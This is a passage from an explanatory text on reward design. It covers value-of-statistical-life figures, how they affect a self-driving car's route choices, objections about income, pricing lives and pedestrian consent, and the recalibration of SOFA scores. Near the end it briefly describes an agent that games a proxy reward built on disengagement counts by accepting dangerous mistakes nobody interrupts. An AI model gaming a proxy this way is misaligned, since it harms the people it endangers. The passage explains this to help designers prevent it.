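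In a 2003 review, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found a median value of a statistical life of about $7 million for American workers, in 2000 dollars. In 2012 the OECD recommended a range of $1.5 million to $4.5 million for its mostly rich member countries, in 2005 dollars. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million in its 2013 guidance and told analysts to also test $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Its figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. Britain's Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million.

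The spread is wide enough to change decisions. Suppose a faster route saves $2 worth of time but adds a 2 in 10 million risk of a death. The added risk costs $1.04 at the lowest of the three American figures from 2013, $1.82 at the middle one and $2.58 at the highest. A car should take the faster route under the first two figures and the slower route under the third.

Expressing rewards in money also leaves open what to compare driving with. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 and a fatal crash costs $13 million, driving breaks even with staying parked at one death per 650,000 trips, or 6.5 million km. That is about 20 times the death rate of American drivers. If the passenger would otherwise take a taxi with a human driver, the car should have to do better than that driver, and comparing it with staying parked is far too lenient.

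### Objections about income and about pricing lives

Richer people can afford to pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. If it rises in proportion, the life of someone who earns half as much is assigned half the value. A self-driving car whose reward function used individual values would then be rewarded for shifting risk to poorer neighbourhoods. Governments usually avoid this by using one figure for everyone in the country, but the figures still differ between countries. In the mid-1990s, a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at about $150,000, which caused an outcry.

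Another objection is that nobody should put a price on a life. Economists answer that the figure describes payments for small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Someone who accepts $1,200 for a risk of 1 in 10,000 may still refuse $6 million for a risk of 1 in 2. This answer supports using the figure for small risks spread over many people, but not for deciding what to spend on rescuing one trapped person.

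Consent is a harder problem for driving. The worker in the example agreed to the risk and received the extra pay, whereas a pedestrian did neither. A designer could set a separate limit on the risk to pedestrians and use money only to compare choices within that limit.

Any finite penalty for a crash implies a price at which crashes trade off against other rewards, even if the designer refuses to name one. In the earlier example, a completed trip earns +100 and a crash earns −400, so if the trip is worth $20, the crash counts as a loss of only $80. Stating the penalty in dollars makes that mistake obvious.

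### Arbitrary intervals and omitted outcomes

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) covers six organ systems and gives higher scores to patients with more organ failure, but there is little reason to think that going from 2 to 4 is exactly as bad as going from 10 to 12. Evidence about patient outcomes would help compare these changes, whereas more precise measurements of inputs such as platelet counts would not. *Interpretable Recalibration of a SOFA–Derived Score* uses deaths among intensive-care patients to learn new thresholds and points. It excluded 90% of the records because measurements were missing, leaving 14,848 patients. The recalibrated points reflect the risk of dying in intensive care, so they may still omit much of what matters to survivors.

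A count of disengagements has a true zero, and 20 is exactly twice 10. But a reward based only on this count gives no weight to a dangerous mistake that nobody interrupts, so an agent would accept any number of those mistakes to avoid one more disengagement. A scale that covers every bad outcome but spaces them badly is often less harmful, because the agent still has some reason to avoid each one.

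When the reward is an agreed score, the designer can change the spacing between the values while keeping their order, then train again and see whether the policy changes. When the reward is a measured proxy, the designer needs to track during training the outcomes that the proxy omits, and stop training if they get worse while the proxy improves.
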